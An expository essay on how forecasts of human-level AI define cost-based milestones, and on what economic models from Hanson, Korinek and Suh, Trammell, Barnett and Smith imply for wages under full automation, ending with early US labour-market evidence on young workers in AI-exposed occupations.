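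A machine's measured cost depends on which input prices are frozen. If compute is an input and its price stays at the year-0 level of $50 a unit, the care machine costs $500 an hour forever, even though manufacturers make compute more cheaply every year. If the frozen prices are those of electricity, metals and the other inputs to making and running chips, cheaper manufacturing counts as progress and a rush to buy chips has no effect. Trammell's own example of an input is electricity, so he probably meant the second version.

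The definition also can't be taken literally for products that contain expensive materials. If a gold ring requires $500 of gold and $50 of labour, a machine that shaped it for free would still need inputs that cost more than the labour. He presumably meant to count only the inputs that replace the labour.

Employers pay the rental price, so it is the better measure for predicting whether they will replace people. Production cost is more useful for turning a capability forecast into a cost-based one, because it doesn't require predicting demand for compute. But production cost is harder to observe, because the $1 for an H100 is an estimate, whereas anyone can look up what a cloud company charges.

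### Choosing the wage

A definition with a fixed wage has to specify whose wage it is. The Future Fund applies a single figure, $25 an hour, to dishwashers and surgeons alike. Suppose a dishwasher earns $12 an hour and a surgeon $150. A dishwashing robot that costs $20 an hour would meet the $25 threshold even though it costs more than the dishwasher. A surgical robot that costs $40 an hour would miss it even though it costs about a quarter as much as the surgeon.

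A list of wages by occupation would correct both results, but high-level machine intelligence is defined by tasks, and people rarely earn a separate wage for each task. A surgeon typing up notes earns $150 an hour, while a clerk may earn $20 for the same work. It seems most sensible to use the pay of the cheapest person who can do the task well, because an employer who only wanted typing would hire the clerk.

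The worker used for comparison may live in another country. Besides the $25 figure, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention that machines would need to cost about $10 an hour to undercut well-paid knowledge workers, which is ten times their figure for the world's median worker. If machine cost halves every year, a tenfold difference in the wage moves the milestone by a little over three years.

The wage also needs to be stated in a particular year's dollars, but the Future Fund did not say which year it meant. With inflation of 3% a year, $25 in 2043 would buy about what $13 bought in 2022, so the test would get steadily harder to meet if the wage were not adjusted for inflation.

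Adjusting the fixed wage for inflation can make it fall as machines get cheaper. Suppose, as an extreme case, that people buy only care. In year 0, an hour's pay of $30 buys an hour of care. By year 5, machines have brought the price of care down to $15.63, so the wage with the same buying power is $15.63, which is also the machine's cost. In year 6, both are $7.81. The adjusted wage follows the machine's cost down, as the market wage did, so the strict clause never comes true.

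The actual effect would be smaller, since people also buy housing, energy and other things. If consumer prices had halved by year 5 and then stopped falling, the fixed $30 wage would become $15, and the milestone would come one year late. Trammell avoids this problem by valuing the machine's inputs at base-year prices, so that both sides of the comparison are in the same year's money.

An hour's wage also pays for work of a certain quality. The Future Fund asked for "the same job", and Trammell compares costs per unit of output, which allows for machines that work faster than people. Neither specifies how good bookkeeping has to be in 2043. Customers may by then expect accounts that update every minute, which no bookkeeper provided for $30 an hour in the base year. Freezing the standard of work along with the wage would be consistent. A machine that met the old standard for less than $30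 would then pass, even if nobody still wanted such basic accounts.

Finally, a list of base-year wages does not cover work that nobody did in the base year. The milestone could be restricted to tasks that existed in that year. This would answer Togelius's objection that people keep moving into new kinds of work, but machines could then reach the milestone while many people earned their living from newer jobs that machines did badly. A single wage such as $25 can cover both old and new work. But if machines could do every job for $25 in 2039, and in 2040 people invented a job that machines could do only for $60, the condition would stop holding. The definition would have to specify whether reaching the milestone once is enough.

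## Definitions that leave wages out

A definition based on a fixed wage requires choosing a worker, a country and a year, which a definition without wages avoids. Some milestones ignore cost altogether, such as human-level AI "at any cost", in Grace's phrase, or AGI as Restrepo defines it. In the desk-and-care example, machines can do both jobs from the start, so they reach such a milestone in year 0, regardless of how wages change later.

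In year 0, though, the care machine costs $500 an hour, so no employer would use it. The main objection to leaving cost out is that a system too expensive to use counts just as much as one that could replace everybody. Several forecasters have addressed this by limiting how much compute the machines may use, rather than how much they may cost.

### AI that could "readily perform" a task

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's choice of repair but not turning the wrench.

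Davidson uses "AGI" for AI that could readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their working practices as the AI requires, and could finish this within a year if they made it a priority. If an office had to spend three years reorganising its records before an AI could keep its books, that AI could not readily perform bookkeeping.

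For milestones below 100%, Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings from that task ÷ earnings from all tasks.

If people earned $2 trillion for checking documents and $40 trillion for all cognitive tasks, checking documents would have a weight of 5%. The weights use only past wages, so later changes in pay cannot affect them. Suppose that in year 0 people spend half their hours on desk work and half on care. A machine that can do only desk work can then do 50% of tasks by value, and the figure stays at 50% after everyone has moved into care. It would drop to zero if the weights were based on current earnings. But like a list of base-year wages, the fixed weights leave out tasks that people invent later.

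The milestone depends on what AI could do, whether or not employers use it for that work. Davidson expected a long gap between the ability and the use. In a forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%. He guessed that, if the AI was aligned with human aims, it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of them to doing more than 95%.

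### The wage comparison in the footnotes

The full *Takeoff speeds report* explains why Davidson ignored cost. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. An A100, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour, performs about 10¹⁴, so ten of them could run the equivalent of a brain for $10 an hour. He therefore expected AI to be cheaper than a person as soon as it could do the task.

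A comparison with human pay justifies the definition but isn't part of it. If pay fell to $5 an hour, AI that met the definition would still meet it, but the comparison would no longer justify ignoring cost.

The $10 figure is also uncertain. Davidson's own best guess for running an AGI with 2020 algorithms was 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would cost $100 an hour at the same rental price. Using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lowest figure for the brain's computation, it would cost $1 million an hour. Better chips and software would lower all these costs, but AI might be able to do the task before that happens.

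Davidson acknowledged in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case tracking when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful. He also noted that demand for chips could push their price back up. But a profitability test reintroduces wages, because the profit from replacing a worker depends on what she earns.

The word "readily" has the same effect. Suppose that in year 5 a care home would have to spend $5 per hour of care to reorganise its work around machines. If carers still earn $30 an hour, a machine that costs $15.63 an hour saves $14.37, which more than covers the reorganisation. If their pay has fallen to $15.63, the machine saves nothing and the home would lose $5 an hour by switching. Taken literally, the definition then implies that AI cannot readily do care work, although the machine is the same. Davidson probably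 wanted only to exclude AI that needs a great deal of reorganisation. Calculating the profit at 2020 wages would do this and be consistent with his weights.

### Enough compute to replace everyone

Davidson distinguishes AI that could readily *perform* a task from AI that could readily *automate* it. Automation also requires enough compute to replace everyone who does the task (a "quantity clause"). If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

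Checking such a clause in the desk-and-care example requires more numbers. Suppose 1,000 people are at work in any given hour, half in each job in year 0. Replacing them takes 500 × 1 + 500 × 10 = 5,500 units of compute. The example gives the price of compute but not the supply, so suppose 1,000 units are available per hour in year 0 and the supply doubles every year.

| Year | Units of compute | Care machine, per hour | Wage | Enough to replace the year-0 workforce | Enough to replace the current workforce |
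|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $500.00 | $30.00 | no | no |
| 1 | 2,000 | $250.00 | $30.00 | no | no |
| 2 | 4,000 | $125.00 | $30.00 | no | no |
| 3 | 8,000 | $62.50 | $30.00 | yes | no |
| 4 | 16,000 | $31.25 | $30.00 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 32,000 | $15.63 | $15.63 | yes | yes |

The quantity clause excludes the $500 care machine without any reference to money, because all the compute in year 0 could run only 100 care machines and there are 500 carers.

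The last two columns differ because everyone moves into care in year 1. Replacing 1,000 carers takes 10,000 units, and the machines that took over desk work use another 500. Davidson points out that earlier automation can make the test harder by concentrating people in the remaining tasks. A quantity clause therefore has to specify which year's workforce it refers to.

In year 4 there is enough compute to replace everybody, but a care machine costs $31.25 an hour and a person $30, so even the weak clause is false. Compute can be plentiful enough to do all the work and still be worth more in other uses. A quantity clause excludes machines that need too much compute, but not machines whose compute is too expensive. It also leaves out the supply of robots, which matters little for Davidson's cognitive tasks but a great deal for real care work.

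The gap between reaching the capability milestone and meeting the quantity clause depends largely on how much computation it takes to train the AI, because the chips that trained it can then run copies of it. Davidson's best guess was that training an AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations. Doing that in about four months requires chips that perform 10²⁹ operations per second, which could run ten trillion copies if each needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. On these figures, the quantity clause is met almost immediately. But if training took only 10²⁸ operations over the same four months, and each copy needed as much computation as before, the chips used for training could run only 100,000 copies.

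The clause is much easier to meet for AI research than for the whole economy. A hundred thousand copies would outnumber the tens of thousands of people Davidson counted as working on software for the most advanced AI, but would be far too few to replace the world's office workers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run many times more automated researchers than there are human researchers.

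### A share of one company's compute

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, uses a milestone that specifies how many AI agents a company can run. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) summarises this milestone, the "superhuman coder", as an AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The full definition replaces "cheaply" with numbers. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers using 5% of its compute budget, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

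A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 of its best coders. Anyone who knew the company's headcount, its compute and the compute each agent uses could check this without knowing its wages. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain in *Timelines Forecast* that they chose 5% because it is roughly the share they expected AI companies to be spending on automated research by then.

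Wages do affect the forecast, though. One of its methods starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The score counts only if the AI's compute costs no more than a human's wages for the same task. Lower pay for engineers would make this condition harder to meet, but it wouldn't change the definition of a superhuman coder.

Lifland and Jurkovic also estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that codes at human cost and speed to one that is fast and cheap enough to run 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed. The median estimate was 6.9 months for Lifland, 6 months for Jurkovic and 13.5 months for a group of professional forecasters. Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with the necessary skills would be "prohibitively expensive" and would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less than a human engineer.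 These forecasters therefore took the objection about cost seriously, but expected it to matter for only months or a few years.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has since revised its milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has these definitions:

| Milestone | Work the AI must be able to do | Limit on compute |
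|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | all the coding at a company developing AGI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | all AI research, with the judgement of the best human researcher | 1% of the company's compute for research, with coding as above |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 95% of remote jobs in the US | half of US AI compute for any 10% of those jobs |

None of these definitions mentions the cost of human workers. For all three, the forecasters imagine introducing the AI into the present day. This holds the workforce and compute constant in the comparison, much as using a fixed wage holds pay constant. Otherwise, a company could get closer to having an Automated Coder by buying more chips or dismissing engineers, even if its AI didn't improve.

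In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to describe two of the milestones by what an employer would prefer. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder has arrived when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the Superhuman AI Researcher similarly: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

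These shorter descriptions do not mention wages or limit the cost, but an employer's preference can depend on both. If human researchers became cheaper, a company would have more reason to choose them, though the effect is probably tiny at the companies in question. Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on 1,000 researchers. Even if the researchers worked for free, it would save only 2% of what it spends on compute, so its choice would depend almost entirely on which team made faster progress.

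### What follows from these milestones

Some of these milestones imply others. AI that could automate every cognitive task could also perform every one. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a superhuman coder cannot arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. In the 2025 model, a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so by any given date an Automated Coder must be at least as likely as a Superhuman AI Researcher.

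If TED-AI can do all white-collar work, as in the November description, it can also do AI research. The detailed definition of TED-AI does not entail a Superhuman AI Researcher, because AI research could be among the 5% of remote jobs it cannot do, or might need more than 1% of a company's compute. The detailed definition also does not entail that AI could automate all remote work at once, since doing 95% of the jobs together might take five times as much AI compute as the US has.

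None of these milestones entails a human-cost clause, because a quantity of compute has no fixed price. To get from a compute limit to the strict clause, a forecaster has to add a premise about prices:

*In every task, the compute that the machines use costs less than the people they would replace.*

How strong this premise has to be depends on the limit. At the company with a $50 billion compute budget, 5% is $2.5 billion a year. With that, a superhuman coder would do the work of 900,000 top coders, at about $2,800 each. The forecaster only has to assume that coders earn more than $2,800 a year for machines to be strictly cheaper at coding, and that assumption is safe as long as coders can do other jobs.

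TED-AI leaves much less room for an AI to qualify while costing more than human workers. Suppose the US has 40 million remote jobs that TED-AI could do, and the country's AI compute rents for $500 billion a year. If TED-AI needed half of that compute to do 10% of those jobs, it would cost $62,500 a year per job, which is less than some remote workers earn and more than others do. If chip prices doubled, the cost would rise to $125,000, but the AI would still qualify as TED-AI.

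The words "in every task" also matter, because machines can be cheaper on average but more expensive in one task. In year 4 of the example, a unit of compute costs about $3.13, so the 5,500 units that could replace the year-0 workforce of 1,000 people cost about $17,200 an hour, compared with $30,000 for the people. But the care machine still costs $1.25 an hour more than a carer, so the "in every task" clause is false.

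## Whether full automation would lower wages

Once machines can do all work, whether compute costs less than the workers it replaces depends on where wages and the price of compute settle. Wages could fall to the cost of the machines. Or, because a machine that can do any job is valuable, its owners could raise its price to the level of wages. Economists have built models that produce each result, and the assumption behind the difference is often easy to overlook.

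The effect of partial automation is less disputed. According to Growiec's *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021), demand for workers usually rises for the remaining steps of a job when machines take over some of them, but falls when machines take over the whole job.

### Wages that follow computer prices

The economist Robin Hanson wrote one of the earliest formal models of this process. His *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) found that wages could fall as fast as computer prices, and the revised version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), reached the same result. In the simplest form of the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, while an intelligent machine counts as an extra worker. Both kinds of machine get steadily cheaper.

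At first an intelligent machine costs far more than a person, so investors buy only ordinary computers. Output per person grows, and wages grow in proportion. This changes once an intelligent machine can earn back its cost. Suppose computer prices halve every two years, investors want 5% interest, and a machine that can do one person's job costs $150,000. Each year its owner needs about $7,500 for interest and $52,000 to cover the machine's loss in value, or roughly $60,000 in total. If people earn more than that, investors add machines until competition brings pay down to $60,000. Two years later the same machine costs $75,000, and people earn about $30,000.

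Meanwhile, annual economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, using figures Hanson considers conservative, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who own a constant share of all capital therefore become much richer even as their wages shrink.

Hanson also lets computers take over jobs gradually, starting where people have the smallest advantage. The wage is then

wage = rent of a computer × people's advantage in the last job that computers have taken over.

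If people are six times as productive as a computer in the last job computers took over, they earn six times the computer's rent. As computers move into harder jobs, people's advantage in the last job taken over grows, which partly or wholly offsets the falling rent. Wages can keep rising if that advantage grows quickly enough, but if it has an upper limit, they eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

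Hanson gives an example in which people's advantage over computers triples between an easy job and a hard one, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22% a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Output per person more than doubles in that time, but his formulas imply that wages fall by about a quarter.

These results rely on computers getting cheaper relative to everything else, and on investors being able to add machines as fast as employers want them. Hanson also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that doubling every input less than doubles output, so that the economy can grow steadily instead of accelerating. He makes an exception for services that only people can provide. If customers always spend the same share of income on being served by a human, wages rise with the economy. But the surveys' definition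 of high-level machine intelligence excludes such work.

In the model, computers can always do every job at some price, and progress lowers that price. A capability milestone that ignores cost would therefore be met from the start, so only cost-based milestones would have dates worth forecasting.

### A threshold before the last task

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. Production requires many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Machines can do the simpler ones, and in those tasks a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. Automation raises productivity because plentiful capital can do more of the work, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks.

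The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, which has ten units of capital per worker and tasks that are very hard to substitute. Amounts are multiples of the wage before any automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Rent of a machine that does one worker's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | less than 0.01 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| 85% | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| 88% | 3.4 | 0.72 |
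| 91% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 82% to 91%, wages fall by 85% and the rent of a machine rises more than sevenfold. At 91%, the wage equals the machine's rent, although only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks. Past that threshold, there are more workers than the human-only tasks require. The surplus workers do tasks that machines can also do and earn the same as a machine, which sets the wage for everyone.

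The threshold is K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. It is 91% with ten units of capital per worker and 99% with 100. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. With the parameters in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages keep growing if the share of tasks reserved for people shrinks by less than 18% a year, with the fastest growth at 9%, and collapse if it shrinks faster than 18%.

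Investment can offset automation's effect on wages only if there are always some tasks that machines cannot do. Otherwise, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within twenty years and within five, and in both cases wages collapse before the last task is automated. In the five-year scenario, this happens after about three years. By their formulas, the wage starts at about 1.40 and ends at 0.50, a fall of 64%. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse but start to rise again around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated.

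Some evidence suggests that rich countries are still on the rising side of this curve. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that wages are highest at a certain labour share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so further automation should raise wages. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. These results are encouraging about the next stage of automation, but they are weak evidence about how full automation would affect wages.

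Trammell accepts that full automation could stop wages from growing, but argues that Korinek and Suh had no good basis for saying that they would settle at a low level. According to Trammell, they fitted a production formula to today's economy and then made capital and labour perfect substitutes while holding one parameter fixed. That parameter sets the relative weights of capital and labour. If capital's weight is *s*, output with perfect substitution becomes

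output = *s* × capital + (1 − *s*) × labour,

and the wage is 1 − *s*. Keeping *s* at 0.3 gives a wage of 0.7, but if *s* rose to 0.8 along the way, the wage would be 0.2. Trammell says that he discussed this with Korinek and confirmed that there was no particular reason to hold the parameter fixed.

This criticism does not quite match the March 2024 version of the paper, which reaches full automation by extending the range of tasks machines can do, without making the tasks easier to substitute. But the final wage still depends on the assumption that capital's only use is to do tasks in place of people. Once machines can do every task, no capital is left to help people work, so the wage equals what people would earn if they had no capital at all, as the first and last rows of the table show. That is consistent with Restrepo's result that total wages end up no lower than in an economy without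 compute, but it is very low compared with modern pay.

### Robots that need equipment

Trammell's own example includes such capital. A robot that replaces a builder still needs a crane, and the crane is just as useful to a human builder. Before there are robots, output is

*Y* = *E*^α × *N*^(1−α),

where *E* is equipment and *N* the number of workers. Here α is capital's exponent, often put at about 1/3, and is unrelated to the compute requirement in Restrepo's model. Then engineers invent a robot that replaces a person perfectly and takes 1/*R* units of capital to make. Now *N* counts people and robots together, and owners of capital choose between making equipment and making robots.

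One more unit of equipment adds α(*N*/*E*)^(1−α) to output. One more worker, human or robot, adds (1−α)(*E*/*N*)^α, which is also the wage. Since a unit of capital makes *R* robots, owners are indifferent between the two uses when

α(*N*/*E*)^(1−α) = *R*(1−α)(*E*/*N*)^α.

Solving this for equipment per worker gives

*E*/*N* = α / [*R*(1−α)],

and putting that into the expression for the wage gives

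wage = (α/*R*)^α × (1−α)^(1−α).

The wage does not depend on the total amount of capital in the economy, because owners who get more capital build equipment and robots in the same proportion as before, so each worker has the same amount of equipment. The table uses α = 1/3.

| Capital needed to make a robot (1/*R*) | Equipment per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 4 units | 1.06 |
| 2 units | 1 unit | 0.67 |
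| 1/8 unit | 1/16 unit | 0.26 |

Suppose people have one unit of equipment each when engineers invent the robot, and so earn 0.67. If building a robot takes an eighth of a unit of capital, owners turn most of their equipment into robots, and the wage drops to 0.26. If a robot takes eight units, nobody builds one until people have four units of equipment each. The wage climbs to 1.06 as capital accumulates, and stays there. The investment causes this rise and would have raised wages without robots. The formula gives a ceiling on pay, which can be well above or well below today's wage.

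General improvements in technology don't change the wage ceiling if they make robots and equipment cheaper to produce by the same proportion. The ceiling falls if robots get cheaper relative to equipment, which is close to what Hanson assumes about computers. If *R* doubled every two years, the wage would fall by about 21% with each doubling. Hanson's pessimism therefore doesn't depend entirely on diminishing returns. Computing has become cheaper much faster than buildings or vehicles, which supports his view for desk work. But a robot body is also equipment, so its cost relative to other equipment may change much less.

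Robots may also be imperfect substitutes, able to produce everything without people but still more productive alongside them. Suppose output is

*Y* = (√capital + √labour)².

With no labour, output equals the amount of capital, so production doesn't require people. But with one unit of labour, increasing capital from 4 units to 100 raises the wage from 3 to 11, even though labour's share of income falls from 33% to 9%.

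Trammell's results for a large increase in capital depend on how well capital substitutes for labour and on how much output rises when all inputs double. For these results, Trammell assumes no change in technology that makes people themselves more productive.

| When all inputs double, output | Capital is a good but imperfect substitute | Capital is a perfect substitute |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles (decreasing returns) | wages may rise or fall | wages fall |
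| doubles (constant returns) | wages rise | wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles (increasing returns) | wages rise | wages rise |

Full automation reliably lowers wages in only one of the six cases, though many people think it obviously would. Trammell thinks they make this mistake because they reason about one industry at a time. If many robots enter a single occupation, its pay falls because the rest of the economy has not grown to match.

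More recent models are just as sensitive to their assumptions. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers wages if it substitutes perfectly for labour but raises them under the paper's main assumptions, in which the two are complements. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that complementarity can hurt workers. In its model, machines get better at a kind of work as data about it accumulate. If the tasks that people perform are essential, the economy produces more of them, which creates the data that machines lacked, and wages stagnate in the long run.

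### Capital that moves away from workers

The reassuring entries in Trammell's table depend on the assumption that all capital is alike, which he says economists in particular tend to forget. Suppose firms can produce goods either with machines alone or with people and equipment, and that machines-only production improves faster. Investors will lend equipment to people only if it earns as much as it would in an automated factory.

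If a unit of capital produces *A* in the automated factory, and production with people uses the same formula as before with α = 1/3, the wage is

wage = (2/3) × √(1/(3*A*)).

The wage is 0.67 when *A* is 1/3. It halves each time *A* quadruples, and approaches zero if *A* keeps growing. People earn less because they work with less equipment. Their skills have not declined, and doubling all inputs still doubles output. Better technology for human workers can offset the fall in wages, even if it improves somewhat more slowly than *A*.

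Investment shifting from workers' tools to AI seems a more realistic danger to wages than robots crowding one another out, at least at first. An investor choosing between a data centre and new tools for nurses will compare what they earn, and if AI can run businesses without staff, the data centre may earn more for a long time. A commenter on Trammell's post gave this as a reason to be more pessimistic about wages than Barnett, whose argument relies on decreasing returns.

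### More workers on the same land

Barnett starts from the production function

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*,

in which *L* is labour, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is the value of a little more labour, or

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*.

An AGI that can replace a person in any job counts as more *L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and the wage starts at $30 an hour. If AGI makes the workforce ten times as large and nothing else changes, the wage falls to about $12. Barnett thinks something like this could happen in the short run, because companies can add chips faster than they can build railways. The world's supply of compute has been doubling every few years, while doubling the American rail network would involve long disputes over planning and permits.

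But AGI could also build factories and roads. If capital grows tenfold along with labour, the wage falls only to about $24. It still falls because *a* + *b* is less than 1, which means returns are decreasing. Barnett expects decreasing returns because production also needs land or other resources that investment cannot create. Copying the whole Earth, land included, would exactly double output, but copying only the workers and machines would less than double it because each would have less land.

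Whether wages fall then depends on technology. With these exponents, a 26% rise in *A* offsets a tenfold increase in workers and capital. AGI that speeds up research could easily produce that rise, and Barnett expects it might keep wages rising for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because even 1% annual progress would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each addition to the workforce lowers pay again.

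Trammell considers decreasing returns a weak force at present, because natural resources receive only a small share of income. He and Barnett mostly discuss different periods, so both could be right. Barnett's formula may even understate how fast wages would fall in the long run, because it keeps land's share of income at 10% however crowded the world becomes. If machines and people can't easily do without land, that share would rise and wages would fall faster.

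Korinek and Suh found that scarce resources matter sooner in their model. In their slowest scenario, machines never master every task, and wages rise forever if no resource is fixed. When a fixed resource receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labor loses its scarcity value after about twenty-five. They also found that if machines automate research, technology can improve fast enough for wages to recover from a collapse. They didn't combine the two effects in one model, so it remains unclear which is stronger.

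### Comparative advantage and scarce compute

The best-known optimistic argument is based on compute being scarce. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) assumes that AI becomes better than people at everything, and argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the same compute can produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less, so the human doctor sees the patient.

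To match the human doctor's $200 of value, the AI would need a fifth of that compute, which could produce $400 of engineering instead. The human doctor is therefore cheaper, even though the AI is five times as good. Smith adds that if AI raised average income to $10 million a year, customers would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

Many readers replied that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that no amount of compute can make comparative advantage irrelevant, since more AI makes society richer, and richer people want more from AI. He concluded that the opportunity cost of compute rises without limit. The first part of his answer is sound, but the conclusion does not follow, because pay depends on the value of the last unit of compute, which can fall while the total value of all compute rises. In the version of the desk-and-care example based on Restrepo's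 model, output grows forever, but the price of a unit of compute levels off at $9.49.

A human doctor can keep her patients and her comparative advantage in medicine while her pay falls. Suppose companies build so much compute that they run out of $2,000 engineering projects, and its value falls to $500 in both engineering and medicine. The doctor still does a fifth as much as the AI, so she can charge $100. If the value falls to $50, she can charge $10. Barnett similarly writes that anybody can find work by accepting a low enough wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that we can't infer from comparative advantage how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

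Smith's case therefore depends on compute staying scarce. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that chipmaking has its own bottlenecks. But the law is poor evidence that compute will remain expensive. Computing became far cheaper over the same decades that factories became more expensive, because each new factory produced so much more of it.

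AI might also compete with people for energy and land. In a discussion called *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant argued that if an AI needs fewer physical resources than a person to produce the same output, it would make more economic sense to use those resources for more AI. People's comparative advantage would then exist only in theory. Smith accepts that this could happen, and compares it to agribusiness on the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short of water. He expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said many readers thought he had promised good jobs, when he had only called them possible. He also described the essay as an argument for some legal limit on data centres, so that they never take too much of the energy and land people need.

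Such a limit could protect wages, but it would also make cost-based milestones harder to reach. Freezing the supply of compute had the same effect in the desk-and-care example, where care machines stayed permanently more expensive than people.

### What the models imply for the human-cost clause

The table compares the models when machines can do every task. Its last column shows whether renting a machine eventually costs less than a wage fixed at its level before full automation.

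| Model | What happens to wages | Strict clause | Weak clause | Machine rents for less than the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, one kind of job | fall with computer prices | not met | met | yes |
| Korinek and Suh, main simulation | fall by 64% | not met | met | yes |
| Barnett, after technology stops improving | fall | not met | met | yes, eventually |
| Trammell, robot takes 1/8 unit of capital | fall by 60% | not met | met | yes |
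| Trammell, robot takes 8 units of capital | rise by 59% | not met | met | no |
| Smith, scarce compute | stay high or rise | not met | not met | no |

The strict clause fails in every row, whatever happens to wages, because machines never end up cheaper than people. In the first five rows, the two cost the same, even where wages rise. In Trammell's expensive-robot case, a person earns 1.06 and a robot also rents for 1.06. In Smith's example, people are strictly cheaper, so the weak clause fails too.

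The weak clause is slightly less certain to be met than the table suggests. In Hanson's version with many kinds of job, computers never quite take over the last few, because people would be cheaper in those jobs. A condition that specifies "every task" would therefore never be met, although one that specifies "nearly all" would be.

In some models, AI is strictly cheaper than people at a particular kind of work for a period. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the workers whom AI can replace earn exactly its price during the transition, and AI becomes the cheaper input only afterwards. But production still uses two other kinds of labour. Korinek and Suh describe a similar period after a sudden breakthrough that lets AI do many new tasks before anyone has built the chips. At first people do these tasks, and compute earns as much as they do. As companies add chips, wages and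 the rent of compute fall together. Once the chips can handle all the new tasks, people move to work that AI cannot do, their pay recovers, and the rent of compute drops below it. In that model, machines can become strictly cheaper because people can move to better-paid work. When machines can do every task, the tasks that the milestone covers include no such work.

High wages can even suggest that a milestone with a fixed wage won't be met. In these models, people who compete with machines earn a lot only if machines are expensive to rent. A forecaster who expects full automation to double everyone's pay should therefore doubt that machines will rent for less than people earn today. She could still expect machines to pass a test based on production cost. In Trammell's model, better technology makes robots ever cheaper to build but no cheaper to rent.

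## What labour markets and AI prices show so far

Most of the models described so far let pay adjust immediately. In practice, employers who need less work done often stop hiring or lay people off long before they cut pay. Economists call wages that respond this slowly "sticky".

Sticky wages make the strict clause easier to meet, because a new machine can cost less than human workers until their wages adjust. In the desk-and-care example, a one-year delay in that adjustment was enough to meet the clause.

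No economy has had machines that can do every task, so nobody has seen how wages respond to them. But AI already competes with people in some occupations.

### Fewer jobs for young workers at much the same pay

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. They found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group by about 4%.

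Since 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had in 2022, the exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

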